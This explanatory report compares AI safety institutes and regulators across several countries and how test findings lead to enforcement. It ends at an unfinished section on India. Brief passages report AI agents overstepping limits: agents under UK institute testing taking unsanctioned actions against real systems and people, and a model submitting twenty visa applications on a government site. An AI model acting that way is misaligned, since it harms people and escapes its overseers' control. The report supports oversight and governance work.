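# National AI safety institutes and AI regulation in emerging economies

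## What is an AI safety institute, and how does it differ from a regulator?

An AI safety institute is a publicly backed body that tests AI systems, researches their risks and helps write standards for them. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and governments elsewhere in Europe, Asia and North America soon followed. Some of these bodies no longer have "safety" in their names. Most of them lack legal power. They can examine an AI model and publish what they find, but unlike a regulator, they cannot order its maker to change it.

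Emerging economies, meaning low- and middle-income countries, now have to decide whether to found an AI safety institute, pass binding rules on AI, or do both. Binding rules are legal duties in force, as opposed to guidance, strategies or bills that have not passed. Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are often discussed alongside emerging economies, but they are high-income countries and are included here only for comparison.

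### From Bletchley Park to an international network

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the UK government announced in April 2023 to concentrate its work on the most advanced models. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The summit dealt mainly with frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest existing capability. General-purpose models can do many different tasks and serve as the base for other products. *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* (Mohanty and Bharadwaj, 2024) recounts that, until the summit, companies had only briefed officials on the risks of frontier models. At Bletchley, the participating companies committed to independent testing.

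The United States put its institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. Japan set up its own in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups the American, Japanese and British institutes together because all three were government bodies with technical staff, a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI, and no regulatory powers. Their resources differed widely. The British institute had around £100 million to last until 2030, while the American one had $10 million for 2024/25 and about a dozen staff.

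At the time, every institute belonged to a high-income country or the European Union. Araujo and colleagues thought that a second wave, more focused on innovation and the benefits of AI, might appeal to developing countries, citing the debate in India. Interest has since spread. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance, maps existing and upcoming institutes in eleven jurisdictions, including India, Brazil, Kenya and China.

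The institutes also have an international network, and published counts of its members have differed between ten and eleven since its founding. At a second summit, in Seoul on 21 May 2024, ten countries and the European Union declared an ambition to build a network by endorsing the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which the UK government published. Germany and Italy were among these eleven signatories, but neither became a founding member. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports that the US secretaries of commerce and state instead named Kenya as the last member in September 2024.

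The ten members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) met in San Francisco in November 2024, when the network issued its mission statement. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten in July 2026: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only emerging economy among them.

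The names of the group and its members have changed more than its membership. In December 2025, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The United States had been its first chair. The UK's own institute had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name in February 2025. The American body became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence because the US government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, 2026, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*).

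### What the institutes do

Most of an AI safety institute's work involves evaluation, which means testing an AI system's capabilities, failures and risks. In early British evaluations, for example, testers set a model tasks to learn whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack, supply expert knowledge of chemistry or biology that might serve a harmful purpose, or take long sequences of actions on its own. They also tried to "jailbreak" it, that is, to get around its safeguards with prompts. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the institute, added harms to society such as biased output and manipulation, some of which the government expected to study only after people had started using a model. The paper also conceded that evaluations might not reveal all of a model's capabilities or prove that its safeguards work.

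An audit, by contrast, is an independent assessment of one particular system in use, with documented findings. The distinction matters because a model can pass an evaluation and still fail once a hospital uses it with its own records and patients. In 2026, Singapore's institute addressed this problem in a piece, which the AI Security Institute summarised, on how to test a whole AI system under realistic conditions instead of the underlying model alone.

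Institutes support their testing with research into better ways to measure models and make them safer, and some share the results as tools. The British institute, for example, released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. But not every institute does research. Japan's announced early on that it would do none and would draw on its partners' evaluations, so a body with quite modest aims can still be called an AI safety institute.

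Araujo and colleagues divide work on standards into two stages. The first is developing a standard, which means working out good practice and writing it down, and the second is setting it, which means turning the text into something that others must, or in practice do, follow. Most institutes stay at the first stage. A text without legal force can still influence other countries. Japan, for example, brought its guidelines for business into line with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. But a company may ignore such a text until a legislature or a regulator makes it binding.

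Institutes also cooperate internationally. The network ran its first joint testing exercise, in which several members shared the testing of the same AI models, in time for the San Francisco meeting, where the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the findings. In 2026 it completed its first guidance on good practice, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, keeping results comparable and getting the best performance from a model. France's institute added advice for evaluators who are short of money, computing power or staff, suggesting that they first decide which decision the test will inform and start with light tests.

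Institutes that cooperate internationally can also promote their own countries' interests. According to NIST's page for the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, one of the American body's tasks is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". An emerging economy that wants both American technical help and strict rules of its own should expect some friction with the United States.

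### What a regulator can do that an institute cannot

A regulator is a public body with legal power to demand information, order changes, impose penalties or stop a product. A sector regulator does this for one field, such as banking, health or telecoms, and can apply its existing powers to AI. For example, a banking regulator could use them if a bank's AI model for loan decisions turned away too many people from one region.

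A banking regulator can require a bank to hand over its records of how it chose the model, what data it fed in and whom it refused. An AI safety institute may ask for the same records, but the bank is free to decline. The British institute's founding paper provided for information-sharing only "on a voluntary basis".

A regulator with a power of inspection can send its staff to examine the system instead of relying on the bank's description of it. Institutes also examine systems, often with more skill because many of their staff are AI researchers, but they have no right of entry.

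If the inspectors confirm the fault, a regulator can order a fix and set a deadline. An institute can report the fault to the bank or to the company that built the model, recommend a remedy and perhaps test again, but it cannot order a fix.

A regulator can fine a company that breaks a rule or disregards an order. An institute's closest equivalent is publicity. CSIS compared the institutes' possible future role to that of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US agency that crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars. Most manufacturers take part willingly because a good rating sells cars. But the comparison supports testing more than it supports testing without enforcement powers, because the agency also writes binding safety standards for vehicles and can order recalls.

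Last, some regulators can block a release or take a product off the market. According to its founding paper, the British institute was "not a regulator", would not be responsible for release decisions and would not try to designate any system as "safe".

Few regulators hold all of these powers in full, and their extent depends on the wording of each statute. The European AI Office comes close to holding them all for general-purpose models. It does much of the work of a safety institute. It can also investigate infringements, request information and measures from model providers, and apply sanctions (Sridhar, *AI Safety Institutes Crop Up Around the World*, 2024).

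Araujo and colleagues give mostly practical reasons why a government might set up an institute without regulatory powers. Such powers bring procedures, appeals and political fights, and a body without them can stay small, hire specialists and move fast. It may also have better relations with the companies whose models it wants access to.

An AI safety institute needs a good working relationship with developers because they control access to their models before release. Outsiders can't query an unreleased model without the developer's permission, and some tests require more, such as a version with the safeguards switched off. If no law obliges the developer to provide this access, an institute can only ask for it. The American body has therefore worked through agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with three more developers in May 2026, as announced in NIST's *CAISI Signs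 Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that the later agreements built on earlier voluntary ones and allowed for tests in classified environments.

Companies can withhold this consent. Press reports in 2024 said that some companies were not giving the British institute the access it wanted, which the institute denied. Araujo and colleagues think a government institute has more leverage than a private tester because companies that refuse may expect stricter laws to follow. If that is right, a government with a small market and no AI bill in prospect has less leverage. Araujo and colleagues also note a concern that a comfortable voluntary relationship may weaken support for effective regulation.

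The developer's consent matters most for tests before release, when the results could still change what the public gets. After release, anyone can buy access to a commercial model, subject to the seller's terms, or download an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer publishes the trained model itself. The American institute, for example, assessed the Chinese company Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 after its release on 16 June 2026, and did not need Z.ai's permission.

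### Who builds AI and who uses it

The developer builds a model, and the deployer uses it in a service. For example, a bank may use it to score loans, or a ministry may use it to answer citizens' questions. One company can be both developer and deployer, but in most emerging economies the two are separate and the developer is abroad.

This is largely because few countries can gather the computing power, money and specialists needed to build frontier models. According to CSIS, almost all the companies behind the largest models in late 2024 were American, counting models above the computing-power threshold at which the European Union's AI Act adds duties. *AI Breakout Capacity*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Anton Leicht and Sam Winter-Levy, judges that even Germany and India cannot build frontier AI alone. China, whose companies build large models, is the obvious exception among emerging economies.

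On demand for the finished product, Sridhar cites a 2024 survey in which around half of government and public service organisations in India wanted to launch services with generative AI.

A deployer can choose a model, write its instructions, restrict its use, monitor the results and switch it off. It usually cannot retrain the model or see what went into it, so it cannot fix some faults. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* reports that speakers at the network's launch described a model that misread a local expression for "waters have broken", a sign that a birth is near, as meaning that someone had thrown away water. A clinic can discover such an error but needs the developer to fix it properly. Open-weight models make the distinction between deployer and developer less clear, because a local company can download one and train it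 further on local speech. That company becomes partly a developer, though its product still contains most of what the original developer put in.

The distinction also determines whom the law can reach. The clinic and the bank are in the country, so a national regulator can give them orders no matter who built the model, but the developer may not have an office there.

### Three ways to combine testing and law

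A government that sets up an institute must decide what happens to the institute's findings. For example, the institute might test a maternity-advice service and discover the error about broken waters.

If the institute **replaces** regulation, the government has created it instead of passing binding rules on AI, and no regulator is responsible for acting on its results. The institute warns the clinic and the developer, who decide whether to act, and perhaps publishes its findings. General law, such as negligence or data protection law, still applies, but a patient or a prosecutor has to invoke it.

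If the institute works **beside** regulation, it sends its findings to a separate body with the power to act on them. The health regulator can order the clinic to suspend the service until it is repaired. The link between the two bodies may be strong, as when a statute requires the regulator to respond, or it may be only a habit of sending reports.

If the institute is part of the regulator, one organisation has both the testers and the legal powers. The office that found the error can itself demand the test records and order the suspension. The European AI Office is set up this way.

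Organisation charts can be misleading about how an institute relates to a regulator. An institute may share a ministry, a building or even a minister with a regulator and still be unable to use its powers, in which case it works beside the regulator and not inside it. An institute may also exist alongside a regulator on paper, but if that regulator has neither the mandate nor the staff to deal with AI, the result for the clinic's patients is much the same as if the institute had replaced it.

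## How do larger and richer states connect testing with enforcement?

A test result makes a model safer only if someone persuades or compels the developer to act on it. The United Kingdom and the United States still rely mainly on persuasion, though the United States has become more forceful. In the European Union and China, officials can demand information about a model and order changes. South Korea also has a binding law, but it gives enforcement powers to a ministry rather than to the country's AI safety institute. Singapore leaves most testing to companies and enforcement to its existing regulators.

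### The United Kingdom

When the AI Security Institute finds a weakness in an unreleased model, it works with the developer to fix it before release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities this way. The institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, also advises the government's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). In November 2026, the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham to brief him on the growing risks.

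But no AI statute lets any of these people order a developer to fix a model or withhold it. The institute has no statutory mandate, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that Parliament would have to pass new legislation before it could compel companies to share models.

British regulators can act once the model is in use. For example, the medicines regulator can take an unsafe AI diagnostic device off the market, and the data protection regulator can fine a company that misuses personal data. These are general powers; as Sridhar pointed out in 2024, the UK gave its existing regulators AI principles to apply but no new powers to apply them. No law requires the regulators to respond to the institute's findings.

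The voluntary arrangement broke down for 17 days in the autumn of 2026. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the institute new models until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), which cites Politico. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. A senior US official said the request was made "because they're American companies". The US administration reversed the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cites the Telegraph.

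A British law requiring developers to submit their models might not have helped in this case. Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to certain US organisations, so a duty that covered only models sold in the UK would not have applied to it.

In July 2026 the institute disclosed a failure of its own, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during its tests. It counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). The minister for AI told Parliament that the institute had stopped the relevant work, investigated, published the results and begun tightening its test environments (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). Because the institute investigated itself, a government that copies it should decide beforehand who supervises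 the testers.

Narayan's statement also describes the closest Britain comes to turning test results into binding rules. Ministers will consider whether to strengthen protections for autonomous AI systems through the cyber-security framework, which includes a forthcoming statutory code of practice, and the institute will supply evidence. A Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would add tougher fines and a duty to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Its duties would fall on essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, so a hospital that uses a model would have to manage the risk, but the developer would have no duties under the bill merely for building the model.

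The British government is divided over whether to bind developers directly, and in October it was struggling to agree on how far rules should go (Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). In late November Burnham called for countries to agree on a set of principles. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails": people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts can check how developers manage the risks, and AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain wants to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies. The institute is to publish details of new international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami.

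The only bill the announcement mentions is the cyber security bill. The government asks AI companies to be transparent and offers them the institute's help with evaluation. The latest Budget also put £500 million towards a package that includes testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. So the institute may well gain staff and influence before it gains any legal power.

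### The United States

The American institute also tests unreleased models by agreement with their developers. The developer learns of any faults, as do federal officials when the tests concern national security. The officials' power to act on those faults depends less on statute than on the White House's influence over companies that are based in the United States and want the administration's goodwill.

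President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 told the government to work "collaboratively with the private sector" on AI security (quoted in EY's *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). Officials then drew up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models and finalised it in August, but the White House had not published it by September (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Goryachev (2026) writes in a personal blog post, *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, that it lets companies submit models up to 30 days before public release. Until the text is published, outsiders cannot check what is supposed to happen after a bad result.

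In practice, the government has gone further than its voluntary framework suggests. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report carried by ChinaTechNews, says the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models and had asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that it approves releases. Stan, citing Bloomberg, adds that earlier in the year the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Such pressure can work faster than a regulator's procedure, but it leaves developers without settled criteria to meet and the public without a written decision to read.

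On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The accord had no dates at first. The companies agreed on them in early December with the administration's AI task force, which is chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence.

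Each company has promised that by 31 December 2026 it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have set minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) reports these dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

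If an auditor finds that a company's safeguards fail, a committee of the company's own board carries out the promised compliance review. The committee may well insist on repairs, since directors have reasons to avoid a disaster, but the accord creates no legal penalty if it does not. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described the terms as an invitation to companies to police themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, which is a fair question, though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules on who may conduct them.

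The task force has used stronger language about incidents. After Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted twenty visa applications through a State Department website, the task force issued a non-binding announcement in October that companies must report and remedy such incidents, and called this a national security obligation. It named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026).

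State law imposes clearer duties. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law therefore connects a company's own testing with a public enforcer, without involving the federal institute. But its future is uncertain because President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws. Federal regulators also keep their general powers, such as the Federal Trade Commission's power to pursue companies that deceive consumers about what their products do.

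### The European Union

The AI Office can both test and enforce because it is part of the European Commission, which has exclusive power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models (Article 88).

Under the EU's AI Act, the developer still tests the model first. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and therefore "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will (Article 52). It must then evaluate the model, including by attacking it as an adversary would, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office (Article 55). None of the other jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped legally requires developers to evaluate their models,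 though the mapping leaves out the United States and China.

A scientific panel of independent experts can also alert the AI Office to a problem (Article 90), and a company that has built a product on someone else's model can complain to the Office that the model's developer is breaking the rules (Article 89). The firm that built the maternity-advice service in the earlier example would have this right to complain.

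The next steps are fairly conventional for a regulator. The Commission can demand documents and information (Article 91). If these are insufficient to judge compliance, or if a systemic risk needs investigating, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts, and it can require access through a programming interface or to the source code (Article 92). If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

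A developer that ignores a request for these measures under the Act risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). The same maximum applies if a developer refuses access for an evaluation. A developer can contest a fine before the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

Developers' duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission has had the power to demand information, evaluate models, order measures and impose fines only since 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Other countries can therefore study a detailed statute, but they have only about four months of practice from which to judge whether the design works.

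Schwab and colleagues report the policy analyst Anton Leicht's view that the Commission's enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, and that the Act's repeated delays are a sign of this. But the Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act mainly concerned high-risk uses such as recruitment, and did not change the August 2026 date for general-purpose models. Enforcement could still be politically fragile, because nearly all the companies that would face the largest fines are American and the US government objects to foreign regulation of them.

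National authorities, rather than the EU's AI Office, supervise most products that contain AI, such as a hospital's diagnostic system. A single fault may therefore involve the AI Office for the model and a national regulator for the product.

### China

In China, a company must pass a test before it can lawfully open its service to the public. The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. Article 17 applies to services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, which is broad enough to cover ordinary chatbots. Providers of these services must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

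In the filing process, the company tests its own model and submits the results to the regulator's provincial office, which can run its own tests before the national office decides. A 2024 technical document, now a national standard, sets out the testing method. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 percent of a set it should answer. The second requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything.

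After launch, officials can inspect a service and require its provider to explain the training data and algorithms (Article 19). They can order corrections and suspend the service (Article 21), and have rule-breaking foreign services blocked (Article 20). Testing and enforcement thus fall largely to the same authority, as in Brussels. Since 1 January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has also covered AI, including the monitoring and assessment of its risks.

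The filing tests focus heavily on content, including political content, so a country that values free expression would not want to copy the list of 31 risks unchanged. They say much less about the dangers the British institute focuses on, such as help with making a biological weapon. In China, work on those dangers falls to several state-linked bodies that cannot give developers orders. Two of them, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, contributed to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). It recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, with thresholds set in advance, when risks are widespread and hard to reverse. The China AI Safety and Development Association, formed in 2025, brings several such bodies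 together as a counterpart to foreign institutes. Developers file with the regulator rather than with these bodies, but the regulator can use their findings.

### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's AI framework act took effect on 22 January 2026. Under Article 32, developers whose systems exceed a computing threshold must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a process for managing safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The act's enforcement decree sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and adds conditions on how advanced and how risky the system is.

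The ministry receives the results. It can demand documents, send officials to investigate, and order a company to stop or correct a violation (Article 40). A company that disobeys faces a fine of up to 30 million won, around $20,000, though the ministry promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Article 12 of the act gives the AI Safety Institute, which is housed in a government-funded electronics research institute, a basis for studying risks and developing evaluation methods. The institute has no enforcement powers, so if it found a dangerous fault, it would have to take the matter to the ministry.

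This is a clear case of an institute working beside a regulator under one statute, but the threshold may leave the regulator with little to do. Schwab and colleagues use the same threshold, 10^26, to decide which countries host a frontier developer. Published estimates put Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, which both make well-known general-purpose models, below it. Europe's lower threshold covers more models but requires more supervision.

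Singapore's institute, based at Nanyang Technological University, does research, while the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority promotes practical tools. AI Verify is a framework and software kit that companies can use to check their systems against principles such as fairness and transparency. Project Moonshot is a similar tool for applications built on language models. In January 2026 the authority added a governance framework for AI agents. The tools and the framework are all voluntary. A company that tests its system with AI Verify is usually the first to learn of a fault, and no AI law requires it to tell anyone else.

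Enforcement comes from the laws of each field. Singapore's health sciences authority can act against an unsafe medical device whether or not it contains AI, and its central bank supervises how banks manage the risks of the models they use. Regulators like these could treat the use of a test kit as evidence of good practice and ask a bank, for example, why it had not used one. This would give a voluntary method some force without a new law.

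### What another country could copy

Founding a safety institute seems to be easier than connecting its work to enforcement. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries from public information and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions, but weaker in evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A newcomer therefore needs to examine how a test finding leads to an enforcement order. In each of the larger and richer states covered here, that link depends on something an emerging economy may lack.

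Singapore's tools are the easiest to adopt, since anyone can download them, but the regulators behind them are much harder to reproduce. If a bank ignores a poor test result, a capable official at the central bank has to notice and have the standing to object. In a country with weak sector regulators, companies using the same tools would in effect be assessing themselves.

The British arrangement depends on money, specialists and good relations with the government of the country where the developers are based. Stan cites Bloomberg's description of the British institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, yet the institute lost access when the US government asked companies to withhold their models. A smaller institute should plan on testing most foreign models after release and treat earlier access as a bonus. The American arrangement is even harder to copy, because it relies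 on the White House's influence over companies whose headquarters, staff and largest customers are in the United States.

Europe's powers depend on the size of its market. Any parliament could copy Articles 91 to 93 almost word for word, but a developer with few customers in the country might withdraw its product rather than hand over source code. Smaller countries may still benefit from the European law, and Schwab and colleagues give two conflicting arguments about this. The first is that developers can divide AI compliance, selling the same model everywhere but giving the full risk assessments only to Europeans, because the extra cost is mostly in documents. The second is that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so a company that has signed the code will find it cheaper to keep one safe version for the whole world.

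Both arguments may be partly right, since a country that receives a model also gets the safeguards trained into it, but not its risk assessment. If so, an emerging economy could ask for the documents the developer has already prepared for the EU. This would add little work for the developer, and so give it little reason to leave.

China's filing system needs officials who can test many services and a state that can block those that do not comply. It also benefits from domestic developers that depend on the Chinese market. A government whose chatbots come from abroad could put the filing duty on the local banks or ministries that deploy them, which cannot leave as easily as a foreign developer can. It would then need to keep the list of covered uses short, or staff would soon receive more applications than they could read.

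South Korea's act requires foreign companies above a certain size to appoint a representative in the country (Article 36), which gives the ministry someone to send demands and orders to. This provision is well suited to countries that import AI. It works only if the market is large enough for companies to think compliance worthwhile, but a demand for source code would require a larger one. The act's computing threshold would be a poor choice for a small country, because a law that applied only to models above 10^26 operations might not cover the ones its own clinics and banks had chosen.

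## What has India set up, and what legal standing does it have?

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, published AI governance guidelines that November, and created a ministerial group to coordinate AI policy in April 2026. None of these steps created new powers over companies. Firms that build or use AI in India are subject to general laws, such as the Information Technology Act of 2000, and to sector regulators, such as the central bank. Until the end of 2025, the government maintained that these were enough. In October 2026 the technology minister said that India now needed a law on AI, but by early December the ministry had not published the consultation paper that is supposed to precede it.

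### The debate before the institute

In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, Chaudhuri (2024), then director of the New Delhi think tank Carnegie India, described two camps among the Indian officials, companies and civil society groups discussing a national AI safety institute. Supporters thought an institute on India's own terms would encourage other developing countries to found theirs, so that richer states would not write the global norms alone. They also thought it could supply skills in testing AI that the government might not have.

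The sceptics, who included policymakers and people in industry, feared another regulatory bureaucracy in a country where several ministries already had their own views on AI rules. Some suspected that India was considering an institute only because the West wanted one. Chaudhuri thought much of this scepticism came from seeing foreign institutes as essentially rule-making bodies. That view was wrong about the British and American institutes, but it made it hard to win support in Delhi for an institute with legal powers.

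Chaudhuri proposed keeping the institute out of domestic regulation and leaving that to the ministries. A leading technology university might host it, with laboratories and cheap computing power for people working on farming, water or health, including technologists from other developing countries. It would have been closer to a research centre than to the British institute, and Chaudhuri thought it did not need to be called an institute.

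The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) then held a consultation. In December 2024 the government told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, that people from industry, universities, civil society and international bodies had discussed the institute's framework, scope and operational model. The government hoped the institute would be "a key pillar in advancing AI governance". The plan that followed gave the institute no regulatory powers, which probably suited both camps.

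The minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the plan at the end of January 2025, along with a large purchase of computing power and a call for Indian companies to build their own foundation models. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the institute would develop methods based on Indian data and suited to the country's languages and social conditions. It would have a hub-and-spoke structure, in which a small central office gives the work to universities, companies and other partners. The IndiaAI Mission, a five-year government programme to build up the country's AI industry, would "incubate" it. The institute therefore began as part of a spending programme, with no statute of its own.

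### What the Guidelines ask each body to do

The ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* on 5 November 2025. An advisory group under the government's principal scientific adviser had started the work in 2023, and a subcommittee's draft drew more than 2,500 submissions. A new drafting committee, chaired by Balaraman Ravindran of the engineering institute IIT Madras, then wrote the final text.

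The committee wanted India to regulate the uses of AI through each field's regulator, and not to regulate the underlying technology. It concluded that "at this stage, a separate law to regulate AI is not needed", based on current risks, and expected that judgement to change. Its action plan lists amendments to existing laws in the medium term and new laws in the long term, but gives no dates for either.

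To coordinate all this, the committee proposed a small, permanent AI Governance Group drawn from ministries, regulators and advisory bodies. The group would set India's overall policy, look for gaps in the law, and issue guidelines on holding firms to existing laws. A Technology and Policy Expert Committee would brief it on new AI capabilities, risks and developments abroad.

The AI Safety Institute would do the technical work. Its proposed tasks include testing AI systems, drafting standards and the metrics and test methods for them, training officials, and advising companies on voluntary safeguards. It would also send risk assessments to the governance group and represent India in the international network of institutes. The committee's chart of institutions lists it among the advisory bodies, alongside NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank.

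The institute's legal role would be limited to explaining the law. The committee suggested that it issue guidance notes, model codes or "master circulars" on how existing laws apply to AI. The last term could mislead, because Indian companies know master circulars mainly from the central bank, which uses them to collect its binding instructions in one document. A master circular from the institute would only be advice, though a sensible company might follow it to avoid trouble with a regulator.

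Enforcement would stay with the sector regulators, which would also issue rules and handle complaints in their fields. The committee advised them to focus on real and present harm and to avoid mandatory approvals or licences unless necessary. It also repeated a central bank committee's recommendation that regulators tolerate a first or one-off error by an AI system, since such systems can fail despite reasonable precautions. A regulator that took this advice might well respond to a first offence with only a warning.

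The committee also wanted a national database of AI incidents, where companies would report their own failures without the threat of penalties. The institute could use these reports to learn which risks matter most in India. Protection from penalties should bring in more reports, but the government would need to decide whether a regulator could still use a report as evidence against the company that sent it.

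### How a recommendation could become binding

The Guidelines are not legally binding. Companies have no duty to follow even the recommendations that sound like law, such as one to "mandate grievance redressal mechanisms", until a body with legal power creates that duty. The body would vary by field.

Banking is the easiest case. If the institute wrote a test for whether a loan model turns away too many people from one region, the Reserve Bank of India could use its existing broad legal powers over banks to make them run the test and report the results. The insurance and securities regulators could do much the same in their fields. But no law obliges any of these regulators to act on what the institute sends, so even a useful test might go unused.

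Health is a harder case. If the institute found a dangerous error in a maternity-advice service like the one described earlier, it would need a health regulator to act. The committee's chart lists two health bodies among the "sectoral regulators and bodies": the Indian Council of Medical Research, which funds research and writes ethical guidance, and the National Health Authority, which runs the public health insurance scheme. The chart includes the health ministry but not the ministry's Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, which regulates medical devices. Before acting, that organisation would have to decide whether an advice service counts as a medical device.

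MeitY itself can make binding rules under the Information Technology Act, and has done so for AI. Rules in force since 20 February 2026 require online platforms to detect and label AI-generated content and to restrict it when it is harmful, according to Nadkarni in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*. By April the ministry was proposing stricter labels that would have to stay visible throughout a video. Press bodies including the Editors Guild of India demanded that the ministry withdraw the draft amendments unconditionally, and the Software Freedom Law Centre warned of censorship. The ministry can make such rules quickly because they do not need a new act of Parliament, and critics may reasonably object to that.

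Such rules also have to fit within an act that is more than 25 years old. The act gives duties and conditional legal immunity to "intermediaries", which receive, store or transmit information for someone else. The definition covers telecoms companies, search engines and cyber cafes. The committee thought the immunity would probably not cover many AI systems, because a chatbot writes its own answers. It asked for an amendment to define what developers, deployers and users each have to do. Until Parliament passes one, a company could dispute at length which duties it has.

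Standards offer another route, if the Bureau of Indian Standards adopts the institute's drafts and the government or a regulator then makes them compulsory.

Parliament has more power than any of these bodies, but its laws may take years to come into force. It passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023, and the ministry had still not issued the act's rules when the committee reported more than two years later. The committee nevertheless cited the act as an existing law that governs the use of personal data to train AI models, though it did not yet offer much help to people whose data companies had already used.

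The government can also bind companies by contract. In October 2026 Vaishnaw said that only companies on an approved list would be allowed to bid for AI projects for central and state government departments (Business Standard, *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*, 2026). The stated aim was to ensure that departments use AI safely. If companies had to pass the institute's tests to get on the list, the institute would have real influence over suppliers without any new statute. The condition would not apply to sales of the same product to a private hospital or bank.

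### Does the institute exist yet?

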